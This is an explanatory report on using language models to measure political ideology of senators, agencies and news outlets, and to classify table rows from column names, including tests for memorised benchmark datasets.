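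The researchers asked ChatGPT to compare senators in pairs because, when asked for a full ranking, it returned partial lists, changed them from one attempt to the next, or refused. When the prompt asked which of two conservative Republicans was more liberal, ChatGPT often replied that neither was, so for those pairs the researchers asked who was more conservative. A second prompt then extracted the chosen name from the answer, and a tie counted as half a win for each senator.

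To turn the answers into a scale, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. A senator "wins" when ChatGPT picks that senator as the more conservative of the two. Each senator i gets a score λᵢ such that:

**odds that A beats B = e^(λA − λB)**

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, ChatGPT should pick A about 88% of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit all the answers, and the researchers rescaled them from 0 to 1. The distances between senators depend on the answers being somewhat inconsistent. If ChatGPT had always followed one fixed ranking, its answers would have shown the order of the senators but not how far apart they were.

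The three runs gave nearly identical scales, with correlations of at least 0.997 (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Wu and colleagues compared the scores with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used measure of US legislators' ideology, which infers positions from recorded votes. The correlation was 0.967 across all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

The figures within each party are more informative, because the party, which the prompt states, is enough to separate most liberal senators from most conservative ones. The state is also a clue, since someone who recognised neither name could still guess that a Democrat from West Virginia is more conservative than one from Massachusetts.

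ChatGPT's rankings also differed from DW-NOMINATE's in ways that make copying unlikely. DW-NOMINATE places Bernie Sanders closer to the centre than his reputation suggests, because he occasionally votes against the Democrats, but ChatGPT ranked him the most liberal senator. ChatGPT ranked Mitch McConnell 2nd most conservative and Chuck Grassley 8th, compared with 38th and 48th on DW-NOMINATE. It also put the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins. On average, a senator's rank differed by about eight places between the two scales.

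Wu and colleagues also used two measures based on how other people see the senators. One comes from a survey in which 1,110 political activists compared senators in pairs, and the other from patterns in campaign donations. The last column of the table gives partial correlations, which show how closely ChatGPT's scores follow one measure when the other two are held fixed.

| Measure | Evidence used | Correlation with ChatGPT's scores | Partial correlation |
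|---|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | Recorded votes | 0.967 | 0.441 |
| Perceived ideology | Activists' comparisons | 0.941 | 0.621 |
| CFscores | Campaign donations | 0.933 | 0.300 |

The strongest remaining link is with the activists' opinions, so ChatGPT's scores seem to combine what senators have done with what politically engaged people think of them.

### Guns, abortion and a later vote

A scale that nobody has published can test whether a model only repeats existing ratings. Most sessions of Congress hold no votes on gun control, so the usual methods, which rely on votes, cannot produce a gun control scale. Wu and colleagues made one by asking ChatGPT which senator in each pair was more likely to support gun control. Some senators ranked differently than they did on the general scale. Sanders, who comes from a state with a hunting tradition, moved to the middle of the Democrats. Mark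 Kelly went from centrist to one of the strongest supporters, and Pat Toomey went from the middle of his party to the most supportive Republican.

Among Republican senators, the new gun control scores explained 21% of the variation in National Rifle Association grades, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. But those grades were public, and ChatGPT may have learned them in training. The researchers therefore tested the scores on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun bill that the Senate passed in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Fifteen Republicans voted for the bill, and the scores helped predict which ones, even with DW-NOMINATE held fixed. By the published coefficient, a score 0.1 higher multiplied a Republican's odds of voting for the bill by about 8.6. That estimate is very imprecise because the analysis included only 45 Republicans, and a 95% interval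 runs from about 1.7 to 43.

ChatGPT's training data predated the vote but could have included information about the senators' reputations. Toomey, for example, had already broken with his party to support background checks, and someone who followed the news closely in 2021 might have predicted his vote from that alone.

The evidence on abortion is weaker because the study includes no later vote. ChatGPT's scores set apart Collins and Lisa Murkowski, the only Republicans who called themselves pro-choice, and Manchin and Bob Casey, Democrats who called themselves pro-life. Within each party, the scores predicted senators' grades from the campaign group NARAL Pro-Choice America better than DW-NOMINATE did. NARAL bases its grades on votes, but the study used grades from the end of 2020, which were available before ChatGPT's training data ended.

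### Asking for a number

A simpler method is to ask the model for the score directly. O'Hagan and Schein (2023) say in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* that they started the project to prove to a colleague that this was a terrible idea. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators who served from 2015 to 2017 and asked it to give each one a number, negative for left and positive for right.

The model scored the whole list in one answer, so each score could depend on the earlier ones. This made the scores comparable within a list, but the order of the names could also affect them. Scores ranged from −5 to 5 in some runs and from −10 to 10 in others. O'Hagan and Schein therefore shuffled the list many times, put every run on the same standard scale and averaged the results.

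The average scores correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. These figures are close to those from the pairwise method, which needs thousands of prompts. But direct scoring is more sensitive to how the prompt describes the scale. On a scale from "libertarian" to "authoritarian", a single politician's scores often fell into two separate clusters, which suggests that the prompt could be read in two ways. A longer explanation of the scale often removed the split.

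O'Hagan and Schein also compared the scores from names alone with scores based on the senators' tweets. They had GPT-3.5 rate 250 tweets by each senator and averaged the ratings. In the best version, the model first set aside tweets without ideological content and explained its reasoning before giving a score. The averages from this version correlated at 0.94 with the name-based scores, although the difference between the parties accounts for much of that correlation. Among Republicans, the two sets of scores matched only when the model wrote out its reasoning.

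The check makes it less likely that the model had memorised a number for each name, since the numbers agree with its reading of the senators' own words. But it does not show that the model weighed any evidence when given a name. O'Hagan and Schein point out that the training text must often link politicians directly to their beliefs, and that repeating those links may take little synthesis.

### Federal agencies before the layoffs of 2025

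A model's memory stops at a certain date, which is usually a drawback but helps when researchers want to know how people saw something before a major event. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative of the Trump administration, coordinated mass layoffs across the US government. The political scientist Adam Bonica found that agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to face layoffs, but this finding relied on a 2014 survey of experts. A new survey would have come too late, because the experts would have known which agencies had lost staff.

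Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, used three models in place of the experts. The models, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, were released before the layoffs began. Wu paired each of 123 agencies with every other, asked the models which agency in each pair people perceived as more liberal, and then built a scale from the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. The scale placed the Environmental Protection Agency among the most liberal agencies and Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the most conservative.

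Llama's scores correlated at 0.90 with the 2014 survey, which more than 1,500 federal executives completed. The correlations were 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral. Agencies have no party label, so party does not raise these correlations as it does for senators. All three sets of scores also reproduced Bonica's finding when Wu controlled for each agency's budget and number of staff.

Wu then created a measure of how far people see an agency as a "knowledge institution", one that creates, distributes or legitimises knowledge. No survey had covered this. The idea came from far-right writers who want to dismantle such institutions and have been cited by Vice President JD Vance. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored near the top. Agencies with higher scores were more likely to have layoffs, even among agencies with similar ideology scores.

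The new measure has much less support than the ideology scale, because there is no survey to compare it with. Its link with the layoffs cannot fully make up for that, since a researcher who tried enough prompts would eventually find some attribute that predicted the layoffs by chance. Wu therefore recommends the method only if theory already suggests that the attribute matters, and if experts could have answered the question before the event but can no longer do so reliably. If experts could never have answered it, the training text probably does not contain the answer either.

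An earlier study by Nicholas Napolio ranked agencies with GPT-4, but Wu notes that nobody can reproduce it because the exact version is unknown and may no longer be available. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model and run it again. A model released before the layoffs also can't have been trained on news of them, though its training data may include earlier political attacks on the same agencies.

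### The political leaning of news outlets

News websites number in the thousands and many are obscure, whereas senators and federal agencies are few and well documented. In *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) gave GPT-4, which had no internet access, the web addresses of 5,877 news websites and asked it to rate each one on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. They compared its answers with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose staff assess the politics and accuracy of news sources.

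The prompt allowed GPT-4 to decline to rate a site, and it declined for two thirds of them. For the 1,975 sites it rated, its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's and differed from them by just under half a point on average. It put only one site at the wrong extreme, rating a far-right site as far left. Its ratings were on average 0.08 points to the left of MBFC's, a small but statistically significant shift.

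GPT-4 did worst on little-known sites. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with MBFC's in the least popular quarter of sites, compared with 0.91 in the second most popular quarter. It was also much more likely to decline to rate unpopular sites. Of 57 sites with no measurable popularity, it rated two and got one right.

In the most popular quarter of outlets, the correlation fell back to 0.77. Hernandes and Corsi suggest this is because the training text contains conflicting views of famous outlets. GPT-4 placed *The Economist* centre-right, while MBFC places it in the centre and two other rating services put it slightly to the left. When rating services disagree like this, it is not clear that GPT-4 made a mistake.

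GPT-4 also left centrist sites unrated more often than partisan ones of similar popularity. A researcher who kept only the rated sites would therefore overestimate how polarised the press is. But forcing a rating would be risky, because when Hernandes and Corsi asked again about 50 of the unrated sites and requested reasons, GPT-4 rated two and cited a lack of information for the other 48. The correlation of 0.89 covers only the sites that GPT-4 rated, and including the other two thirds would probably lower it.

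### The reliability of news outlets

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Its main benchmark was NewsGuard, a company that rates outlets from 0 to 100. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), NewsGuard scores each site on nine apolitical criteria, and researchers usually treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

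Six models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, classified 2,286 English-language sites. In the main test, they had the text of each homepage. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did less well on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. On the 916 sites that MBFC had also rated, the models were often more than 90% accurate for sites of high or low credibility. They were less accurate on sites of medium credibility, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three quarters of these unreliable.

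Loru and colleagues drew equal samples of left, centre and right-leaning sites and found that the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets. They think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, which makes a respectable conservative outlet resemble a conspiracy site. The reasons models gave for an "unreliable" label fit this explanation, as they prominently featured "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label.

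Loru and colleagues then removed the homepage and gave two of the models only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Calling every site reliable would give an F1 of about 0.68 for the reliable class, so the addresses alone were informative. For GPT-4o mini, the homepage added almost nothing. A user who supplies a page for a model to assess may therefore get little more than the rating the model would have given from the address alone.

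In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three open models to rate the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets, given each outlet's name and country. Their ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

A larger audit by Yang and Menczer in 2025 found much weaker agreement. According to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), nine models rated sites by name, and their ratings correlated with expert ratings at only about 0.50. The choice of outlets probably explains part of the difference. Wenzel Neves and colleagues needed outlets that the public had rated in surveys, so nearly all of theirs were well known.

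None of these benchmarks establishes the truth about an outlet. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of the credibility that image-reading models assign to eight news brands, treats agreement with MBFC only as agreement with one professional standard. The standards also differ somewhat. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC and NewsGuard, so a model could not match both perfectly.

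### Published ratings, reputation and judgement

Sceptics have good evidence that models have read about the ratings they seem to reproduce. ChatGPT could correctly define DW-NOMINATE and the other measures of senators' ideology. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of rating services and found MBFC or AllSides in 1.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, almost none of Llama's and none of Mixtral's.

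Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the models matched the experts by recalling the experts' ratings or by evaluating the outlets. Checking whether a model mentions Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) does not settle this, because a model can mention MBFC without having memorised its rating of that outlet, or use a memorised rating without naming the source.

Copying is easier to test for with senators, because a copy should reproduce the original's peculiarities. ChatGPT did not reproduce DW-NOMINATE's peculiar placement of Sanders, and the gun control scale had no published original to copy. These results give good support to Wu and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT was not simply repeating DW-NOMINATE. None of the studies of news outlets has an equally clear result, and copying remains a serious possibility in them because thousands of MBFC ratings are online.

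But ruling out copying does not show that the model used judgement. Sanders's position at the far left and Toomey's support for background checks were both widely known, so a model could reproduce them without analysing any votes. All the results for senators could come from a model that has learned what people write about each politician on each issue. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the scores as a blend of behaviour and perception, and say they do not know how the model weighs the two.

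These methods are best described as measuring reputation in the training text, which may not match public opinion. In the study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, the models' credibility ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.36 to 0.44 with those of Democrats, and at roughly zero or below with those of Republicans. The models' ratings were far closer to MBFC's, perhaps because journalists, academics and fact-checkers write much of the text about which outlets are credible.

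Whether this is a problem depends on the question. Wu asked how people perceived the agencies, so reputation was the right thing to measure. Someone deciding whether to believe a news site wants to know how accurate its reporting is, and reputation is only indirect evidence of that. Loru and colleagues call the risk "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking.

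Asking several models does not remove the risk. In Yang and Menczer's audit, the models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79, much more strongly than with the experts' ratings. The models had probably learned similar reputations from similar text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Obscure and recently changed names

Models recall obscure facts less well than popular ones, and an obscure politician, agency or outlet may have no reputation to recall. Yang and Menczer found that larger models tended to decline to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones were more likely to make errors. Asking a model to compare two minor agencies can hide this problem, because it can pick one even if it knows little about either.

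Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate the credibility of 60 news sites as low, medium or high from its own knowledge. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers' own system, which never saw the sites' names, used Llama 3.3 to check articles for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and classified the sites with 92% accuracy. Half of the sites had launched after Llama 3.3 was released. The rest were established, but the test used only their articles from after the release.

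The comparison does not clearly show that reading works better than remembering, because the new system had the advantage of learning from MBFC's ratings of the other sites in the collection. GPT-5.5 also reached only 58.9% in a broader test in which it could read up to five articles per site, so new sites were not its only difficulty. The errors of an older method, which relies heavily on a model's prior knowledge of each outlet, are more informative. Most of them fell on the 30 newly launched sites, which made up only a tenth of the collection.

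A model can also misjudge a well-known person or organisation that has changed. Suppose a senator spent ten years as a moderate, at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then one year as a hardliner, at 0.8. If the model's score simply averaged equal amounts of text about each year, it would be about 0.44, barely above the senator's old position. A newspaper with a new owner presents the same problem.

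Information about later events can also distort how a model classifies politicians from an earlier period. Because of this risk, Wu and colleagues chose the most recent Congress that ChatGPT's training data covered. O'Hagan and Schein used a 2023 model to score senators who served from 2015 to 2017, so some of the scores may reflect what those senators did afterwards.

Both problems shrink when the model reads what a politician or outlet has recently published. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) had models place 100 tweets by each senator on a left-right scale and averaged the results. With the best models, these averages correlated above 0.90 with scores based on the senators' votes. This method works for politicians the model has never encountered, and the user can choose texts from the relevant period. However, the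 result depends on the quality of the texts, and politicians may tweet differently from how they vote.

### Telling recall from inference

A simple first test for senators would be to replace each name with an invented one but keep the party and state. If an invented Democrat from West Virginia gets nearly the same score as Joe Manchin, the model has inferred the position from party and state, and the name has added little. The difference between the two scores shows what the model associates with Manchin himself.

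Researchers could test whether a model has memorised ratings of news outlets by comparing outlets that MBFC rated before the model's training data ended with outlets it rated only later. The two groups would need to have received similar amounts of coverage, since raters tend to start with well-known outlets. If the model matched MBFC much better on the first group, it would probably be recalling the ratings. Researchers could also use outlets whose ratings changed after the training data ended, if the evidence for the change was public before then. A model that gave the new rating could not have copied it, but one that gave the old rating might be repeating it.

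Researchers could also give the model a senator's votes and statements without the name. If the model placed the senator accurately, that would show it can infer a position from evidence, but not that it does so when given only a name. Testing that would require control over the training text, which Allen-Zhu and Li had when they trained small models on invented biographies. Researchers could similarly invent politicians, describe their votes and speeches in the training text, and include published ratings for only half of them. If the model could then place the other half correctly from their names alone, it would have inferred their positions from the votes and speeches.

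## Classifying table rows from column names, and the problem of memorised datasets

A table of hospital patients usually leaves out their names, so a language model can't use anything it learned about them in training, but it can still use general knowledge. If two columns are headed "age" and "glucose", a model that has learned from medical writing how blood glucose relates to diabetes can classify patients by whether they are likely to have the disease, without any labelled examples. An ordinary classifier is given only the numbers and has to learn the same link from patients with a known diagnosis.

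A good score does not prove that a model works this way, because the model may have seen the rows and their answers during training. Many of the tables researchers use as tests have been online for years.

### From a row to a sentence

To classify a table row with a language model, a program first writes the row as text. The row for a patient aged 52 with a glucose level of 148 becomes "age = 52, glucose = 148", or "The age is 52. The glucose is 148." The program then adds a question to the prompt, such as "Does this patient have diabetes? Yes or no?", and the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" give the patient's score.

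Studies of this method usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with diabetes a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to nine public datasets with T0, an open model with 11 billion weights. Without labelled examples, T0 scored 0.84 on Income, which asks whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year, and 0.82 on Car, which rates the quality of cars. It scored 0.68 on Diabetes and only 0.54 on Heart. The Heart score may be low because all the patients in that dataset were candidates for a heart procedure, and knowing who tends to get heart disease in the general population may not help much in telling them apart.

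To see which columns T0 relied on for Income, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, to T0's answers and another to the true answers. The five features that counted most towards a high income in T0's answers were capital gains and four levels of education, and all five were among the top seven in the real data. However, T0 wrongly ranked a master's degree above a doctorate.

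The researchers then altered the prompts. One version listed the values without the column names. Another attached the names to the wrong columns, so a person's age might appear under "education". A third kept the names but consistently swapped the values within each column. All three lowered the scores when T0 had few or no labelled examples, and swapping the values did the most damage. But when the researchers fine-tuned T0 on labelled rows, the wrong names stopped mattering after about 16 examples, and by 256 all the versions had nearly caught up with the original. With enough examples, T0 could learn what each column meant without relying on its heading.

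The best evidence that T0 used general knowledge comes from the private records of a US health insurer, which T0 is unlikely to have seen. Without examples, it scored between 0.67 and 0.71 at predicting death, surgery and hospitalisation. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, was the condition that counted most towards a prediction of death, and patients with it were in fact 2.7 times as likely to die as those without it.

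### What the names and the task description are worth

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, measured how much of a zero-shot score depends on this kind of wording. Their benchmark, TabLens, includes 24 established datasets. They replaced the column names with placeholders such as "x1", replaced the task description with a bare request to sort rows into classes 0 and 1, or did both. The table gives the average AUC.

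| Prompt contains | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and description | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.677 |
| Names only | 0.682 | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.637 |
| Description only | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.589 |
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.564 |

Removing both lowered the four larger models' scores by 0.10 to 0.14. For Qwen3-14B, the drop was more than half of its advantage over guessing. In three of the four models, supplying both raised the score by more than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because a heading such as "glucose" is most useful when the model has been told that the question is about diabetes.

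The real loss is probably larger than reported, because Grushina and colleagues subtracted any AUC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.40 became 0.60. This is a common convention, but a user without labelled rows can't tell when a ranking is backwards and so can't make this correction. It also inflates the score of a model with no relevant knowledge, because about half of that model's AUCs will fall slightly below 0.5 and the correction moves them slightly above it.

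TabLens shows how large this effect can be. It includes artificial tables with labels set by a random formula and no meaningful column names. A zero-shot prompt gives no clue to the formula, so the average AUC should be 0.5, yet GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B both scored about 0.60 on the simplest tables. Much of the 0.56 to 0.63 in the bottom row of the table above may therefore come from the scoring.

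The same problem affects the study's conclusion that zero-shot classification works only below a certain level of complexity. On the artificial tables, scores fell towards 0.5 as the number of columns grew. But the scoring method alone could produce such a decline, because an arbitrary ranking also agrees or disagrees less strongly with a random formula when there are more columns.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, ran a similar test but measured accuracy instead of AUC. They gave four models six fairly recent datasets, then replaced the column names with numbers and the categories with "Class 0" and "Class 1". Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average dropped from 67.1% to 47.0%.

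These figures probably overstate the loss. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Glioma, a dataset about grading brain tumours, dropped from 89% to 34%. With only two classes, reversing every answer would have given 66%, so more than half of the drop came from not knowing which class was which. The effect also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points on Personality, but by less than five on Paddy, a dataset about rice growing, because the models did poorly there even with the names.

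### How many labelled rows do the same job

A user with a few labelled rows can choose an ordinary classifier instead. The strongest in TabLens was TabPFN-3 Plus, a neural network trained on artificial tables to learn from a small number of labelled rows. With eight labelled rows, it averaged 0.721 across the 24 datasets, and with 16 it averaged 0.772. The best zero-shot score was 0.733, so on average the language models' prior knowledge was as useful as between eight and 16 labelled rows.

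Language models can also use examples, which moves the crossover slightly later. With 16 examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 0.784, still just ahead of TabPFN-3 Plus. It fell behind with 32 examples, scoring 0.792 against 0.814, and further behind with 64, scoring 0.801 against 0.845. Examples also made the wording of the prompt less important. Removing the names and the description lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 0.137 without examples, 0.036 with 16 and 0.026 with 64. None of the five language models is a frontier model, and stronger ones may stay ahead up to a larger number of examples.

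Results on individual tasks vary widely around the average. In the tests by Hegselmann and colleagues, XGBoost, a widely used classifier that combines many decision trees, needed 128 labelled rows to match T0's zero-shot score on Income and 32 on Car, but only eight on Heart. Among the eight TabLens datasets published after October 2024, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.995 on one for classifying stars as giants or dwarfs and 0.522 on one for predicting whether callers to a Kuwaiti health hotline were satisfied. Astronomy textbooks explain how a star's brightness and colour relate to its size, but there is no comparable rule for predicting a caller's satisfaction.

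Tables with free text, such as product reviews or job adverts, are a partial exception. When Grushina and colleagues kept only the text columns of eight such datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 with no examples, while TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.539 with 16 examples. When they restored the other columns, TabPFN-3 Plus again scored higher, with 0.719 to GPT-4o-mini's 0.677.

### Asking for rules instead of labels

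Labelling every row with a language model is slow and expensive. In *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024) asked the model for rules instead. Their method, FeatLLM, prompts GPT-3.5 to consider how each column is likely to relate to the question, and then to write ten rules for each category using a few labelled rows. A rule for diabetes might be "glucose is above 140". The model also writes the code that checks each row against the rules. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each rule, which cannot be negative:

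**score for a category = sum of the weights of its rules that the row satisfies**

Suppose a patient satisfies two diabetes rules with weights of 1.2 and 0.5, and one "no diabetes" rule with a weight of 0.7. The scores are 1.7 for diabetes and 0.7 for "no diabetes". The probability of diabetes depends on the difference, 1.0, and comes to about 73%. FeatLLM repeats the whole procedure 20 times and averages the probabilities.

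With four labelled rows, FeatLLM had an average AUC of 0.779 on 11 datasets, compared with 0.655 for logistic regression. With 16 rows, the gap was smaller (0.807 against 0.763). Prior knowledge again mattered most when examples were scarce. Leaving out the step about how columns relate to the question lowered AUC by 0.050 with four rows and by 0.015 with 16.

Checking a row against rules takes a fraction of a millisecond, while prompting GPT-3.5 took almost half a second. But rules do not seem to give better labels. When Grushina and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both methods on the 24 established datasets, direct prompting scored 0.774 with 16 examples and the rule-based FeatLLM scored 0.749.

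Qiu and colleagues turn the model's rules into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. Their method, LLMT, first gives the model the column names, descriptions and categories, but no rows, and asks for rules with a confidence score for each. A program then builds the tree. At each branch, it starts with the rules the model was most confident in and picks the one that best separates the labelled rows by category. Finally, the model reviews the conditions leading to each label and can change the label if it gives another one a probability above 70%. One published tree for Diabetes has only one question, whether glucose is below 125.

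With two labelled rows per category, LLMT averaged 75.3% accuracy across eight datasets, and logistic regression averaged 67.6%. On the three datasets with results for larger samples, logistic regression overtook LLMT at 48 rows on one, nearly caught up at 32 on another, and was still two points behind at 32 on Diabetes. But a version of TabPFN averaged 74.8% on the same eight datasets without using the meaning of the columns. LLMT beat TabPFN on six of the eight, so its rules seem to help, but much less than you would expect from its lead over logistic regression.

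Models can also rely too much on simple operations when they propose features. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) asked four models to build new columns from existing ones with a fixed list of operations. These ranged from simple operations, such as multiplying two columns, to more complex ones, such as ranking each employee's salary within their department. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of OpenFE, a program that tries many combinations and keeps the ones that improve prediction.

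OpenFE used ranking within groups most often, for 13% of its features. GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication 32% of the time, and five operations made up 94% of its features. On average, the features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made a standard classifier slightly worse. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, used grouping more often and improved the classifier, though by less than OpenFE did. Knowledge of what the columns mean was evidently not enough for the larger models to choose useful calculations, so it makes sense to test proposed features on labelled rows before keeping them.

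### Testing whether a model has seen the dataset

Removing the column names makes it harder for a model to apply general knowledge, but also to recognise a famous dataset. The drops in performance in the masking tests could therefore come partly from the model no longer recalling rows it had memorised. Qiu and colleagues chose newer datasets for this reason, including two computer-generated ones, and they acknowledge that masking alone can't rule out memorisation.

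A memorised dataset is a public dataset whose rows or labels the model can reproduce, so that its score there overstates its ability. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this:

- **Header test:** the model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue it word for word.
- **Row completion:** the model sees several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the next one.
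- **Feature completion:** the model sees a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and has to supply it.
- **First token:** the model sees consecutive rows and has to give only the beginning of the next one. Its accuracy is then compared with always giving the most common beginning.

A model that repeatedly passes memorisation tests must have seen the data, because nobody can work out a stranger's name or the fourth decimal place of a measurement. Failing is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the data, since it may have memorised rows that the test prompts do not bring out.

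GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets that had been freely available online before 2021. GPT-4 could also continue Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris from random places, so it had memorised essentially all of each dataset. For Adult (the source of the Income task) and a housing dataset, there was evidence of memorisation only for the opening rows, which appear in many online tutorials. The models showed no sign of having memorised any of the five datasets that were newer or had not been freely available.

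Smaller models seem to memorise less. Grushina and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B to fill in missing cells from the TabLens datasets that the models appeared to recognise. GPT-4o-mini got 53% right on Adult, compared with 38.5% for informed guessing, and Qwen3-14B showed a weaker sign of memory for one other dataset. Küken and colleagues used three of the tests by Bordt and colleagues and excluded eight of their 35 datasets because at least one model failed the check.

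Comparing old datasets with new ones is another way to look for memorisation, but the new ones may be harder. In TabLens, GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot AUC was 0.731 on the established datasets and 0.664 on the eight new ones, a fall of 0.067. The AUC of TabPFN-3 Plus, which was trained on artificial tables, fell by 0.043. Memorisation might explain the remaining 0.024, but that difference is too small to interpret with only eight new datasets.

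### The same table in four formats

Bordt and colleagues found a better comparison, which is to change how a table looks without changing the problem. They gave the models 20 labelled rows and presented each dataset in four formats:

- **Original:** the values as they appear in the public file.
- **Perturbed:** the same table with small changes to individual digits, and with names and ID numbers made unrecognisable.
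- **Task:** new wording with the same meaning, so that "BMI" becomes "Body mass index", along with rounded numbers and no mention of where the data came from.
- **Statistical:** columns called X1, X2 and so on, with numbers rescaled to a common range and words replaced by codes.

The table shows GPT-4's average accuracy on the five memorised datasets and on four of the five new ones.

| Format | Memorised datasets | New datasets |
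|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Perturbed | 85.2% | 69.5% |
| Task | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| Statistical | 74.4% | 54.8% |

The falls within each column are better evidence of memorisation than the 20-point gap in the top row, because the new problems may be harder. Between the original and task formats, GPT-4 lost about six points on the memorised datasets and nothing on the new ones. Rewording alone therefore does not lower performance, and the six points most likely came from recognising the data. GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorised datasets in the original format, but on only one in the task format, by a single point. It did not beat logistic regression on any new dataset in the original format.

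Accuracy fell in both columns between the task and statistical formats, by more than 15 points on the new datasets. This supports the idea that GPT-4 was using prior knowledge about the datasets' columns. The result for the fifth new dataset, Spaceship Titanic, fits this explanation. It describes a fictional disaster with invented column names, and removing the names reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

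Memorising the rows did not always help. GPT-4 could recite the Diabetes dataset but classified only 74% of the patients correctly, compared with 78% for logistic regression, and rewording the table lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. GPT-4 may have stored the labels but failed to recall them when asked about a single patient, as happened with some of the Wikipedia facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

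### Dividing a score into its sources

Comparing scores across these formats gives an estimate of how much each source contributed. On Titanic, for example, where the task is to predict whether a passenger survived, GPT-4 scored 65% in the statistical format, 80% in the task format and 96% in the original. Always answering "died" would score about 62%, the share of passengers in the dataset who died.

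| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | | 62 points |
| Learning from the 20 examples | 65 − 62 | 3 points |
| Knowledge of the columns | 80 − 65 | 15 points |
| Memorised rows | 96 − 80 | 16 points |
| **Total** | | **96 points** |

On this estimate, almost half of GPT-4's 34-point advantage over always giving the most common answer came from memorised passenger rows. By the same subtraction, 20 points of its advantage on ACS Income, a newer dataset built to resemble Adult, came from knowledge of the columns and one point from memorised rows.

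The division assumes that each change of format removes only one source. The statistical format also turns familiar numbers into awkward ones such as −1.13, which may make the examples harder to learn from. If so, the 15 points include some of the benefit of the examples. The task format may leave a few passengers recognisable, which would make the 16 points too low. The three points for the examples could also be due to chance, since the standard error is about two points.

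The Titanic calculation also assumes that the order of the steps does not matter, but the results from TabLens show that it can. Without names, description or examples, Qwen3-14B had an AUC of 0.596. It reached 0.733 with the names and description alone, 0.748 with 16 examples alone, and 0.784 with everything. Adding the names and description first raises the AUC by 0.137, and the examples then add 0.051. In the other order, the examples add 0.152 and the names and description only 0.036. The two sources overlap, and the shared part is counted towards whichever comes first. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention, though not the only one, and gives about 0.09 for the names and description and 0.10 for the examples. The Titanic calculation adds the examples first, so it may understate how much knowledge of the columns contributes.

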